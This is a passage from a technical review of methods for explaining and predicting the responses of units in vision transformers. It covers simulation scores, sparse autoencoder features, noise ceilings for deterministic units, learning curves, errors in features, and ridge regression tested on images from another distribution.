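| MAIA | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, and also came first on ResNet-50. The evidence for its lead is stronger in some columns than in others. The SigLIP prior favours explanations generated partly with SigLIP. With the 1% prior, the lead over CLIP-Dissect on the ViT is only 0.03, with a standard error of nearly 0.02 on each score. The order of the methods is the same in all three columns for the ViT, but on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect was fourth in simulation and second with the 1% prior. Simulation therefore seems a fair but imperfect guide to which explanations people will find accurate. The absolute scores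 are less certain because raters' mistakes lower them.

The human scores aren't strictly held out, because most of the methods generated their explanations using the same images that the raters judged. This overlap should have little effect here. If none of 8,438 concepts were related to a neuron, the highest correlation would typically be below 0.02 on 50,000 images.

The simulation column is directly comparable with the 0.35 that Oikarinen and Weng reported, because the neurons and scoring method are the same. Explanations with one concept score 0.30, so further concepts add only 0.05 on average. Longer explanations from other methods can score far lower. Clustered Compositional Explanations averaged 0.06 with 15 concepts per neuron, though this comparison is a little unfair because the method is designed for a map of responses across the image and its concept list lacks many of the animal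 species in ImageNet.

### Splitting units into simpler ones

In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) split a neuron that responds to several unrelated things into subunits, instead of writing a longer formula for it. They collect the tokens that activate the neuron most and, for each token, multiply every incoming weight by the value that arrives through it. The products show which inputs drove the neuron. They then cluster tokens with similar patterns and turn each cluster into a subunit with its own share of the incoming weights. The shares add up to the original weights, so the subunits' values add up exactly to the original value and the network's computation doesn't change.

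To test the subunits, Bağcı and colleagues adapted the simulation score. They used one version of SigLIP 2 to choose one concept per unit on training and validation images, then used a larger version to predict the responses to held-out images. In the last block of a base-size DINOv2, the average correlation was 0.10 for the original units and 0.34 for the subunits.

The DINOv2 units appear to be the 768 outputs of the MLP rather than the neurons in its middle layer. Their score of 0.10 is therefore better compared with the 0.15 for residual coordinates in ViT-B/16 than with the 0.30 that ViT-B/16's neurons scored with one concept. Even the closer comparison involves different networks and simulators, so the 0.10 doesn't show that DINOv2's neurons are harder to predict than those of ViT-B/16. Scores within the DUNE study are comparable with one another.

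Most of its other entries are sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. The hope is that each direction, usually called a feature, stands for one concept. The best of these scored 0.33, only slightly below DUNE. The most basic scored 0.11, hardly better than the original units. Unlike sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the layer, DUNE reproduces it exactly.

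The study also shows that held-out prediction is useful because units with coherent top images can still be hard to predict on other images. When vision-language models judged which units had the more coherent set of top images, a method called Semi-NMF won most often, in 78% of its comparisons, while DUNE won 67% of its own. But Semi-NMF's one-concept score was only 0.26.

### Other tests of sparse autoencoder features

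In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) tested sparse autoencoder features from DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard ViT. They cut each image into a 4 by 4 grid and had a model caption each square. They gave a language model the captions and responses for five strongly activating images, and it wrote an explanation of the feature. The same model then used only the captions to predict the responses to five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The average correlation between predicted and actual responses ranged from 0.02 to 0.43, depending on the autoencoder, network and dataset.

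The method measures something real, since shuffling the captions reduced one average from 0.35 to −0.01. In a survey, 16 people did the same task for two features. The language model's scores correlated with theirs at 0.62 on 14 images (95% interval 0.13 to 0.87), which is weak evidence that the two agree.

The top score of 0.43 doesn't mean that these features are more predictable than the neurons of ViT-B/16. Half of the test images were chosen because they strongly activate the feature, and even Pearson's correlation failed the sanity checks on samples of this kind. The same model also wrote and applied each explanation, so it could repeat the same misunderstandings in both steps.

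Two studies of DINOv2 on ImageNet pictures ranked the same two types of autoencoder in opposite orders. Chiaburu and colleagues found scores of 0.28 for the plainest type and 0.08 for one called TopK, while Bağcı and colleagues found 0.11 and 0.27. Their autoencoders had very different settings, so the type alone is a poor guide to how predictable the features will be. The TopK version in the first study kept about a fifth of its features active at a time, and the one in the second kept 20 out of roughly 6,000.

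In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) fed a blank white image to the vision transformer inside a vision-language model, artificially switched on one feature, and prompted the language model to describe the image. Steering the model this way can avoid mistakes caused by things that often appear alongside what a feature detects. For one feature, an explanation based on the images that activated it most described a bird perched on a branch among blossoms, while steering produced a description of a dense tangle of thin branches with berries.

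In one test, a segmentation model marked the area that each explanation describes, and this area was compared with the patches where the feature was active. The overlap (shared area divided by combined area) averaged 0.21 both for steering in Gemma 3 and for explanations based on top images. The test used only the five held-out images that activated the feature most, so false alarms on other images did not affect the score.

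Another test generated new pictures from each explanation and checked whether they activated the feature more than random photographs did. Explanations from steering had an AUC of 0.68, and explanations from top images had 0.72 to 0.79, depending on how the images marked the active region. Combining the two sources of evidence gave 0.79 to 0.84. These results are useful for comparing ways of writing explanations, but they can't be compared with a correlation of 0.35, because neither test measures how strongly the feature responds across ordinary images.

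### Low-level features

All of these tests describe units in words, and most of the words are nouns. No published study appears to use ridge regression to predict the responses of ViT units from low-level features, such as Gabor energies or colour statistics. Studies commonly use ridge regression in the opposite direction, to predict brain responses from a vision model, as in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*.

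Such a study would be most useful for early ViT blocks. In the first stage of ResNet-50, the label version of Linear Explanations averaged only 0.10, compared with 0.23 for the larger SigLIP vocabulary. A vocabulary of edges and colours might do better still, or early ViT units might depend on something that neither list contains.

*Extremely coarse learning objectives* uses a validation set to pick the network layer that best predicts each brain area. A study of ViT units could easily use the same design to choose between Gabor energies, colour statistics and concept scores for each block. This would show where in the network concept scores start to predict unit responses better than Gabor energies do.

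## What a noise ceiling means for a unit without noise

Oikarinen and Weng tested written descriptions of ViT-B/16's neurons and found an average correlation of 0.35 with the real responses. For neurons in a brain, random variation in responses would account for part of the shortfall from 1, so neuroscientists would judge the score against the noise ceiling instead. An artificial unit's responses have no noise, so its ceiling is 1 and the shortfall must come from the features, the form of the model or the number of images.

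### The classical ceiling

Suppose an experimenter shows each image n times. The response on repeat k is s + eₖ, where s depends only on the image and eₖ is random noise with mean zero, independent across repeats. Across images, s has variance S, and the noise has variance N. Averaging the n repeats leaves s unchanged and reduces the noise variance to N/n, so the averaged response has variance S + N/n.

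A perfect model predicts s. Its covariance with the averaged response is S, because the noise is unrelated to s, and therefore

r² = S² / [S · (S + N/n)] = S / (S + N/n)

*Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) gives the same expression. With S = N = 1 and four repeats, the ceiling is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The perfect model's R² is also 0.8, since its error variance is 0.25 out of a total variance of 1.25.

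The experimenter can't observe s but can estimate S from the repeats. Sahani and Linden, in *How Linear are Auditory Cortical Responses?*, do this with the variance A of the averaged response, which should be S + N/n, and the average variance B of single responses, which should be S + N. Solving for S gives (nA − B)/(n − 1). In the example, A = 1.25 and B = 2, so the estimate is (5 − 2)/3 = 1.

Split-half reliability is another way to estimate the same number. The experimenter averages each half of the repeats separately and correlates the two averages across images. Each half has a noise variance of 2N/n, so the correlation is c = S/(S + 2N/n), or 0.67 in the example. This is too low for the full average, which uses twice as many repeats, so the Spearman-Brown correction, 2c/(1 + c), raises it to 0.8. The result varies slightly with how the repeats are split, and there are 92,378 ways to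 halve 20 of them, so Schoppe and colleagues recommend estimating S directly.

The 0.8 is the ceiling on r², while the ceiling on r is its square root, 0.89. Confusing the two can badly inflate a score. In *The unbiased estimation of the fraction of variance explained by a model*, Pospisil and Bair (2021) compared published corrections on simulated neurons with four repeats of 362 stimuli. When the model truly explained half of the noise-free variance, the uncorrected r² averaged 0.25. Six of the corrections, including their own, performed about equally well, but one averaged 0.63 and another, which used the Spearman-Brown formula, averaged 1.04. The ceiling on r² was 0.5, so the right correction is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. Mistaking that ceiling for the one on r and squaring it gives 0.25/0.5² = 1.0, which is probably how the largest error arose.

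Valid noise corrections can measure different things. Schoppe and colleagues compare *signal power explained*, which divides the reduction in variance by S, with the normalized correlation, which divides r by its ceiling. They prefer the normalized correlation because signal power explained can be very negative for predictions with the wrong scale. For a noiseless artificial unit, signal power explained becomes R² without its penalty for a wrong mean, and the normalized correlation becomes r.

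Ceilings vary widely between recordings. Pospisil and Bair found a median S/N of 3.5 for neurons in a motion area of the brain, with about ten repeats, for which the formula gives a ceiling of 0.97. For one set of calcium-imaging recordings, with about 50 repeats, they found a median S/N of 0.01, which gives a ceiling of 0.33. An R² of 0.3 would therefore be close to the ceiling for the calcium-imaging recordings but far below it for the motion-area neurons.

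### When the ceiling is 1

For a ViT unit that gives the same response on every pass, the noise variance N is 0, so the noise ceiling S/(S + N) is 1 for any number of repeats. One pass per image is enough, and the raw R² needs no correction. If an encoding model scores 0.42, it leaves 58% of the variance unexplained, none of it due to randomness in the unit.

The noise ceiling matters when comparing artificial units with brains. The Brain Encoding Response Generator's documentation page *utah_array-tvsd-vit_b_32* describes a model that predicts electrode recordings in monkeys from ViT features, and reports accuracy as a percentage of a ceiling estimated from 30 repeats of 100 images. An r² of 0.42 would be 70% of a ceiling of 0.6, but only 42% of an artificial unit's ceiling of 1.

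The ceiling is 1 only if the researcher's code is deterministic too. A common source of randomness is dropout, a training method that sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. If the researcher forgets to switch it off, the unit's response varies from pass to pass. Averaging over many passes is a poor remedy because nonlinearities after the dropout can make the average differ from the response with dropout off.

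Random crops have a similar effect. Training code often cuts a random rectangle out of each photograph, and the crop may leave out a dog that the photograph's label still lists. If cropping adds a variance of 0.2 to a variance of 1 between photographs, the ceiling with one crop per photograph is 1/1.2 = 0.83. Using the same fixed crop for the responses and the features restores a ceiling of 1.

Computer arithmetic is a much smaller problem. Computers round after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) explains that a single graphics processor usually gives the same result on every run, but different types may add the terms in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports identical results from multiplying the same two large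 matrices 1,000 times in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format.

But changing the batch size can change the result. Yashwanth (2025), in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication*, multiplied a vector by a matrix, first alone and then as part of a batch of 16. The two results differed by about 0.0012 in bfloat16 and 0.0005 in another 16-bit format, a relative error between one part in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The matrices were random, not weights from a trained network, and errors may grow from block to block in a network. Even so, an error of one part in 100 would lower the ceiling only to 0.9999.

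Cruz Romero and Maldonado Guerra (2026), in *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant*, ran a small convolutional network on a Raspberry Pi. Switching the software component that does the calculations changed the output for all 1,000 test images, but never the predicted label. After they converted the network to 8-bit integers, switching no longer changed the outputs. So low precision doesn't have to add noise. The 8-bit network is a slightly different function from the original, but it can be perfectly repeatable.

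Nearly dead units are the exception. If a unit's response varies across images with a standard deviation of only 0.002, an arithmetic error with a standard deviation of 0.001 gives N/S = 0.25 and lowers the ceiling to 0.8. To estimate N in any of these cases, a researcher can pass a few hundred images through the whole pipeline twice, changing the order and batch size the second time, and halve the mean squared difference between the two sets of responses.

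### Three sources of the shortfall

With noise ruled out, the shortfall has three possible sources. The features may lack information that affects the response, the response may depend on the features in a way that a weighted sum can't represent, or there may be too few images to find the best weights. The table shows how to tell them apart for a unit whose encoding model has a held-out R² of 0.42.

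| Model | R² | Gain over the row above | What the gain measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, held out | 0.42 | | |
| Ridge regression, extrapolated to unlimited images | 0.50 | 0.08 | Too little data |
| Flexible model with the same features, held out | 0.68 | 0.18 | Nonlinearity |
| Perfect prediction | 1.00 | 0.32 | Missing information, at most |

Missing information can limit prediction even though the unit is deterministic. Two photographs may both have the labels "dog" and "grass" but produce responses of 3 and 5. No function of those labels can predict both responses, and its best prediction is the average response to all images with the same labels.

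The 0.32 is an upper limit because the flexible model may not be the best function of the features. If a better function scored 0.75, at most 0.25 would be due to missing information and at least 0.25 to nonlinearity. With only a few yes-or-no labels, the researcher can estimate the missing information directly. Five labels divide the images into at most 32 groups. The variance within the groups, divided by the total variance, is the share of the variance that no function of the labels can explain. With 20 labels there are about a million possible groups, so most images could be the only one in their group, and the researcher needs a flexible model instead.

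The split depends on the list of features and the set of images as well as on the unit. If the features are the pixels themselves, no information is missing, because the response is a function of the pixels. The whole shortfall is then due to nonlinearity and too little data, although a flexible model trained on 10,000 images would fall far short of proving this. Adding a feature can also let a linear model capture a part of the response that was nonlinear in the original features. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for a dog on a lawn and 0 for an empty lawn, a dog on a street and an empty street. If the four kinds of image are equally common, the best linear model using "dog" and "grass" has an R² of 0.67. Adding "dog on grass" as a third feature raises the R² to 1.

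### Learning curves

The extrapolated score of 0.50 comes from a learning curve. The researcher fits the encoding model to random subsets of the fitting images of increasing size, chooses λ afresh each time, and scores every fit on the same held-out images. Results like these would give the numbers in the example:

| Fitting images | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out R² | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

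Before rounding, the gains from each doubling are 0.066, 0.047 and 0.033, so each gain is about 0.71 times the one before. If that continues, all future gains add up to 0.033 × 0.71/(1 − 0.71), or about 0.08, and the limit is 0.50. More generally, the researcher can fit the curve

R²(m) = R²∞ − a/mᵇ

where m is the number of fitting images, R²∞ is the limit, and a and b are constants. Here b is 0.5. The limit is sensitive to the shape of the curve. If each gain were 0.6 times the one before, the limit would be 0.47, and with a ratio of 0.8 it would be 0.55. A single extrapolated number therefore needs a range around it.

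Theory helps in choosing b. *Generalization Error Rates in Kernel Regression* (Cui, Loureiro and colleagues, 2021) studies a form of ridge regression with infinitely many features. The rate at which the error approaches its limit depends on how quickly the variance of the features falls from one direction to the next, and on how much of the response lies along the high-variance directions. The paper combines these into an exponent, here called q. With a well-chosen penalty, the gap to the limit falls as 1/m^q without noise and as 1/m^(q/(1+q)) with noise. For q = 1, doubling the number of images halves the gap without noise and multiplies it by 0.71 with noise.

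For an artificial unit, the part of the response that no weighted sum of the features can predict acts as the noise. The theory assumes that noise is independent of the features, which isn't strictly true of this part, so the slower rate is a reasonable expectation but not proven. Cui and colleagues also show that a curve can start at the fast rate and change to the slow one as more images are added, in which case extrapolating from the early part would underestimate the remaining gap.

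The gap is usually small when there are few features. With p features and m images, where m is much larger than p, the gap for an unpenalized fit is roughly (1 − R²∞) × p/m. For 100 features, 8,000 images and a limit R²∞ of 0.50, this is 0.006. A researcher who gets 0.42 from 100 named concepts should therefore try better concepts or a nonlinear model before collecting more images.

The score on the training images provides a rough check on the extrapolation. Sahani and Linden point out that for least squares this score overestimates, on average, how well the best linear model would do, while the held-out score underestimates it. The best linear model's performance should therefore lie between the two. In their recordings from the auditory cortex of mice and rats, a wide gap remained even after they extrapolated both scores to zero noise, with the training score at 40% of the predictable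 variance and the held-out score at 18%. They attribute the gap to a linear model of a nonlinear neuron fitting the region around its training stimuli better than anywhere else. The same can happen with an artificial unit, so a difference between its training and held-out scores isn't evidence of noise. The check is useless when there are as many features as images, because least squares then usually fits the training images perfectly.

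### Why some directions take longer to learn

*A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* breaks the error of ridge regression down by direction in feature space. Canatar, Feather and colleagues (2023), in *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment*, use it to explain how well artificial networks predict brain responses. The theory assumes deterministic responses, which is an approximation for neurons but accurate for artificial units. In the notation used earlier for ridge regression, the expected held-out error is

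1 − R² = C · Σᵢ Wᵢ · [κ/(dᵢ² + κ)]²

Here Wᵢ is the share of the response's variance along direction i, dᵢ² measures how much the fitting images vary along it, and C is a factor common to all directions. The effective penalty κ is λ plus a contribution from the directions that the images don't yet determine well, so it can be well above zero even when λ is tiny.

The term in brackets is the fraction of the weight that ridge regression with a penalty of κ would lose. Ignoring C, a direction contributes 1% of its share of the variance to the error when dᵢ² = 9κ, 25% when dᵢ² = κ, and 81% when dᵢ² = κ/9. More images increase every dᵢ², so the fit improves first along the directions with the most variation.

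Canatar and colleagues tested the formula on 516 layers from 32 networks, including ViTs. The predicted and measured errors agreed closely, with an R² of 0.97 for two higher visual areas (3,200 images) and 0.9 for two early areas (135 images). All the fits used the same tiny penalty, so the test doesn't directly cover a λ chosen by cross-validation.

The theory also implies that the ranking of two feature sets can depend on the number of images. Suppose half of a unit's variance lies along strongly varying directions of set A and the other half along directions too weak to learn from any realistic number of images. For set B, 20% lies along strong directions and 80% along moderately weak ones. With few images, A scores about 0.5 and B about 0.2, but with enough images B overtakes A. A study that compares concept scores with another network's activations as feature sets should therefore show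 a learning curve for each, not a single score.

Weak directions also make it hard to distinguish the effect of too little data from the effects of nonlinearity and missing information. If a tenth of the response's variance lies along directions that would take a billion images to learn, the learning curve will look flat long before it reaches a billion. When the curve is extrapolated, that tenth will be attributed to nonlinearity or missing information, although a linear model could in principle predict it.

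### Choosing a flexible model

*Modern Machine Learning as a Benchmark for Fitting Neural Responses* compares simple models of neurons with neural networks, gradient-boosted trees, and ensembles of several methods to measure how much predictable activity the simple models miss. A researcher can use the same methods on an artificial unit. A boosted-tree model is a sum of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. A tree can split first on whether there is a dog and then on whether there is grass, so it easily represents the unit that responds only to dogs on grass.

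The flexible model must use the same features, fitting images and test images as the ridge regression. It can easily do worse than ridge when there are thousands of features and few images. If it scored 0.45 in the example, below the linear limit of 0.50, the researcher could conclude only that missing information accounts for at most 0.50, not that the response is linear.

The flexible model also doesn't identify the kind of nonlinearity. Sahani and Linden tried the simplest kind, a curve applied to the linear model's output, which explained only about 3 percentage points more of the predictable variance. Their neurons probably needed interactions between features. An output curve is a sensible first choice for an MLP neuron, because the neuron applies GELU to a weighted sum, but the named features may be a poor match for the inputs to that sum.

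### A regression that has to succeed

All of this depends on correct code, which can be tested on responses known to be linear. Sahani and Linden tested their method on simulated neurons that were linear except that negative firing rates were set to zero, and correctly got a score close to 1. A ViT already contains linear responses for such a test. The pre-activation of MLP neuron j at token t is uⱼ·zₜ + cⱼ, which is exactly linear in the normalized vector zₜ, so a ridge regression that predicts it from the 768 coordinates of zₜ must reach a held-out R² very close to 1.

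The researcher can record both at the class token for 10,000 images and run them through the same code as the real features. A score near 0 suggests the images are in a different order in the two files. A score that is high but clearly below 1 may mean the smallest λ in the grid is too large, or that the code recorded the token's vector before normalization, which is not linear. The test also works with mean pooling, because the mean of uⱼ·zₜ + cⱼ over tokens is uⱼ times the mean of zₜ, plus cⱼ. It does not work with maximum pooling.

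The fitted weights may differ from uⱼ even when the predictions are perfect. Normalization removes one direction of variation from zₜ, and the images can't determine the weight along that direction.

Predicting the neuron's output after GELU tests the flexible model in the same way. The output is still an exact function of zₜ, so no information is missing. If the inputs are normally distributed and the pre-activation has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the best linear model has an R² of 0.72, and the remaining 0.28 is due to nonlinearity. A good flexible model should recover nearly all of that 0.28. If boosted trees reach an R² of only 0.85, they probably also miss a lot with other large feature sets, so the limit they give on missing information is too high.

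### Errors in the features

Noise in the predictors limits the score too, even for a perfectly deterministic unit. Suppose the response is exactly βx, where x is the true amount of grass in the image and has variance V. The researcher measures x with an independent error of variance E. The squared correlation between the response and the measured feature is

r² = (βV)² / [β²V · (V + E)] = V / (V + E)

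The right-hand side is the feature's reliability. A single predictor with a reliability of 0.8 limits R² to 0.8, however many images there are. Two independent measurements of equal quality would then correlate at 0.8, so labelling some of the images twice and correlating the labels gives an estimate of the reliability. Averaging the two measurements raises the reliability to 1.6/1.8 = 0.89, by the Spearman-Brown formula. Schoppe and colleagues, and Pospisil and Bair, describe corrections for noise in the responses, so those corrections don't remove this limit.

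Yes-or-no labels can have a much lower limit. Human raters who judged neuron explanations had an error rate of 13%. If mistakes at that rate are equally likely in both directions, one rater's label has a squared correlation with the truth of 0.55 for a concept present in half of the images, but only 0.05 for a concept present in 1% of them. A unit that responds to exactly the rarer concept would therefore look almost unpredictable.

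When a model has several predictors, errors in them can also make the wrong feature look important. Suppose a unit responds only to sky, and the "sky" scores have a reliability of 0.5. Suppose also that average blueness is measured exactly and has a correlation of 0.8 with the true amount of sky. Blueness alone explains 64% of the variance and the sky scores explain only 50%, so a researcher might conclude that the unit responds to blue.

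In the three-part split, errors in the features count as missing information, so part of the 0.32 may be due to bad labels rather than missing concepts. Measuring the features again reveals random errors in human labels but not errors in an image-text model's scores, because those errors are the same each time.

### Retrained copies

Another possible benchmark is a second network with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. The researcher uses the activations of a layer in this second network to predict the unit in the original. If that prediction scores 0.70, a score of 0.42 from named features is 60% of the second network's score, but 0.70 should not be treated as the ceiling.

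But 0.70 is only a benchmark, because the original unit is deterministic and the network that contains it predicts it perfectly. A list of named features could beat the copy if the original learned something by chance that the copy did not, such as a response to watermarks. Nonlinearity and too little data also lower the copy's score. Still, if the copy predicts the unit much better than the named features do, the list probably lacks something that training produces repeatedly.

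Retrained copies can serve as repeats if the question is about networks trained this way rather than about one unit. The differences between copies are then the noise, and S/(S + N/n) applies. The researcher would first have to match the units, because unit 87 in one copy has no particular relation to unit 87 in another. Dravid and colleagues found that the share of neurons with a close match falls as networks grow, so this ceiling would cover only a minority of the units in a large ViT.

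Fitting the same encoding model to different images doesn't produce repeated measurements of the unit's response. Brain Encoding Response Generator provides four simulated "repetitions" for each image, each from a model fitted to a separate part of the training data. The spread among them reflects how much the fitted weights depend on the choice of training images, and would exist even if the recorded responses had no noise.

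## Testing on images from another distribution

A random split puts the same kinds of photographs in the fitting and test sets. If two properties usually occur together in one set, they usually occur together in the other, so a model that relies on the wrong property can still score well. Removing every leak between the sets doesn't help, because the properties are still correlated in both.

Suppose a unit responds only to texture, and its response equals a texture measure t with mean 0 and variance 1. The researcher has only a shape measure s, also with mean 0 and variance 1. Furry textures mostly appear on animal shapes, and t and s have a correlation of 0.9 across the photographs. The best prediction of t from s is 0.9s, which has a mean squared error of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so R² is 0.81 on new photographs of the same kind.

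The researcher then tests the same model on edited images in which texture and shape are independent, such as furry teapots and dogs made of brick. The error is t − 0.9s, and its mean square is 1 + 0.81 = 1.81. R² therefore falls to −0.81, which is worse than the 0 that guessing the mean response would score.

The unit computes the same function f on both sets, but the best weight on shape is 0.9 for the photographs and 0 for the edited images, because shape predicted the response only through its correlation with texture. If texture were among the features, the best weights would be 1 on texture and 0 on shape for both sets. The best weights can change with the images whenever the features leave out something that drives the unit.

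They can also change when the response is a curved function of the features. Suppose a unit's response is the square of a greenness measure x. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line is x − 1/6, with an R² of 0.94. On greener images, with x between 1 and 2, the same line has an R² of −0.77, because the response there rises three times as steeply.

A shift can raise the score. If texture and shape matched perfectly in the new images, the error would be only 0.1t and R² would rise to 0.99. A high score on a second set of images is therefore reassuring only if its correlations differ from those in the first set.

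### Ridge regression under a shift

Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, write the error of a ridge model on new images as

error = (ŵ − w₀)ᵀ Σ₀ (ŵ − w₀) + σ₀²

where ŵ holds the fitted weights, w₀ the best weights for the new images, Σ₀ the covariance of the features on the new images, and σ₀² the variance that the features leave unexplained there. In the texture example ŵ = 0.9, w₀ = 0, Σ₀ = 1 and σ₀² = 1, which gives 0.81 + 1 = 1.81 again.

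The error can grow even if the best weights stay the same. Take the earlier pair of features, "fraction of grass" and "average greenness", with 50 fitting images, a correlation of 0.98 and a penalty of 10. Suppose the unit's response is exactly the grass feature. Because the two features are so alike in the fitting images, ridge regression gives grass a weight of 0.50 and greenness a weight of 0.41. R² is 0.98 on similar photographs but 0.58 on images where grass and greenness vary independently, with plenty of green walls and dry lawns.

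*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives the expected error for a family of methods that includes ridge regression. The formula contains an *overlap matrix*, which compares the variation of the new images along each direction in feature space with that of the fitting images. In the grass example, its entry is about 0.5 for the sum of the two features and 50 for their difference. The 50 photographs hardly determine the weight on the difference, and the resulting error is 50 times as large on the new images.

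The theory also predicts that a shift can lower test error. Canatar and colleagues took 1,000 images of handwritten 8s and 9s and changed how often each one appeared in the test, looking for the mixtures with the lowest and highest expected error. The best mixture gave a lower error than a test with no shift, and the results closely matched the theory in experiments with trained networks.

With enough fitting images, the fitted function approaches the true one, except for any part the features can't represent. More photographs would therefore fix the grass example, and with 50,000, ridge would keep 99% of the weight on the difference. The texture example would remain a problem however many photographs were used, because the features can't represent that part of the function.

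Cross-validation on the original photographs doesn't pick the best λ for the new images, and there is no general rule for correcting the choice. A smaller λ would improve the score on the new images in the grass example, but a larger λ would improve it in the texture example, because any weight on shape lowers the score there.

### Designing a shifted test

In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe a protocol that is easy to apply to artificial units. They applied it to neurons in monkeys, most of them in the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. Seven monkeys viewed 8,233 photographs over 109 sessions, and ridge regression predicted the neurons' responses from the activations of eight pretrained networks.

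Most of their splits use an attribute that a computer can measure: hue, saturation, contrast, intensity or colour temperature. A *high hold-out* on contrast tests the model on the quarter of the images with the highest contrast and fits it to the rest. A *low hold-out* tests on the lowest quarter. A *mid hold-out* tests on images between the 42.5th and 62.5th percentiles, so the model only has to interpolate between fitting images on either side. For comparison, a random split also holds out 25% of the images, which leaves the same number for fitting as the high and low hold-outs.

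Another set of splits is based on the distance between images. Madan and colleagues picked a random seed image and sorted the others by their distance from it in the feature space of a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network. They drew the fitting images and an ordinary test set from the nearest 80%. They discarded the images between the 80th and 90th percentiles to leave a gap, then used those between the 90th and 95th as a "near" test set and those beyond the 95th as a "far" one.

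For a named feature, the best attribute to split on is whatever the feature might be standing in for. If "sky" predicts a unit, the obvious alternative explanation is blueness. The researcher can fit the model to ordinary photographs and hold out images of grey skies and blue walls. This is a fair test of a model that has only "sky". It is harsher on a model that has both "sky" and "blueness" if the researcher has removed every such image from the fitting set, because the remaining images can't separate the effects of the two features.

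Holding out categories tests whether a description is too narrow or too broad. For a supposed dog unit, one could fit the model on images without spaniels or terriers, then test it on images of them. Holding out all the dogs would be a mistake, because the "dog" column would be zero for every fitting image and ridge regression would set its weight to zero.

Changing the dataset, for instance from photographs to sketches, is easy but alters many things at once, so a drop in the score doesn't identify the cause. The features may also fail. An image-text model might not recognize a sketched dog, and the encoding model would then make a wrong prediction from the wrong dog score, even if its weights were good. A few hundred human labels on the new images would show how often this happens.

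Editing an image can change one property while keeping the others the same. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) suppresses shape or texture in images while keeping encoding models of the human visual cortex fixed. With an artificial unit, a researcher can also record the response to every edited image and compare the predicted change with the actual change. If replacing a dog's outline with a teapot's changes the predicted response by 2 and the actual response by 0, the unit doesn't depend on the outline, at least in that picture.

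### How much of the score survives

Madan and colleagues divided the squared correlation on the shifted images by the squared correlation on the random test images. With high hold-outs, this ratio ranged from 0.66, for CLIP features and a shift in colour temperature, down to 0.20, for ViT features and a shift in saturation. Poor scaling of the predictions can't explain the loss, because rescaling them doesn't change the squared correlation. They also found that the ranking of the eight networks changed drastically from one shift to another.

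Part of the drop may come from the test images themselves. If contrast drives a neuron, its responses vary less within the highest-contrast quarter than across all images, so the correlation can fall even if the errors are no larger. A useful control is to fit a second model to a random three quarters of all the images and test it on held-out high-contrast images. If it also scores poorly, the drop comes from the images being hard to predict, not from the shift.

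Madan and colleagues measured the size of a shift as the average distance from each test image to the nearest fitting image. This measure had a rank correlation with performance of −0.45 across the attribute splits and −0.49 across the distance splits, and it predicted performance better than two more elaborate measures. They call it a strong predictor, which seems generous because a rank correlation of −0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variance in the ranks. Some of the remaining variance probably comes from differences between recording sessions, which don't arise with artificial units.

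Gifford, Cichy and colleagues (2026), in *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision*, found a similar result in people. Encoding models fitted to brain responses to natural scenes did worse on 284 synthetic images, which included noise, spiral gratings and single words. Accuracy tended to be lower for image classes farther from the fitting data, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The difference in explained variance between features from a ViT and from AlexNet, an older convolutional network, was also larger on synthetic images (up to 25 percentage points) than on natural scenes (at most 10).

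A shift within ordinary photographs also lowered the scores. Gifford and colleagues grouped the natural scenes into 15 clusters by the brain responses they produced and tested on images from the most distant cluster. The scores were between those for ordinary test images and those for synthetic ones. For an artificial unit, it is safer to form the clusters from another network's features, as Gifford and colleagues did in a control analysis, because clusters based on the unit's own responses would restrict the range of responses in the test set.

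Accuracy doesn't always drop on images from another distribution. *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* describes models of neurons in the primary visual cortex, fitted either to photographs or to one of four kinds of synthetic texture made from them. Each model predicted responses to all five kinds of image about equally well. The textures preserved many local statistics of the photographs, and these neurons respond mainly to local structure, so the shift may not have changed most of what drives them. Units in early ViT blocks might behave the same way.

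### Whether the features or the weights failed

A low score on new images could mean that the features lack something, or only that the weights are wrong. Three scores help distinguish these cases. For the first, the researcher freezes everything, including the means and standard deviations used to standardize the features, and computes R² on the new images. For the second, the researcher refits only a scale and an offset to half of the new images and scores the other half. For the third, the researcher refits all the weights to the same half and again scores the other. The table gives these scores for the examples above, assuming plenty of new images.

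| Unit and model | Similar images | New images, frozen | Scale and offset refitted | All weights refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture unit, shape feature | 0.81 | −0.81 | 0 | 0 |
| Grass unit, grass and greenness features | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Squared greenness, greenness feature | 0.94 | −0.77 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the squared example, the model still ranks the images correctly, and its predictions need only a steeper slope. The grass model has the right features but the wrong weights. Neither rescaling nor reweighting would fix the texture model, because shape no longer carries any information about the response.

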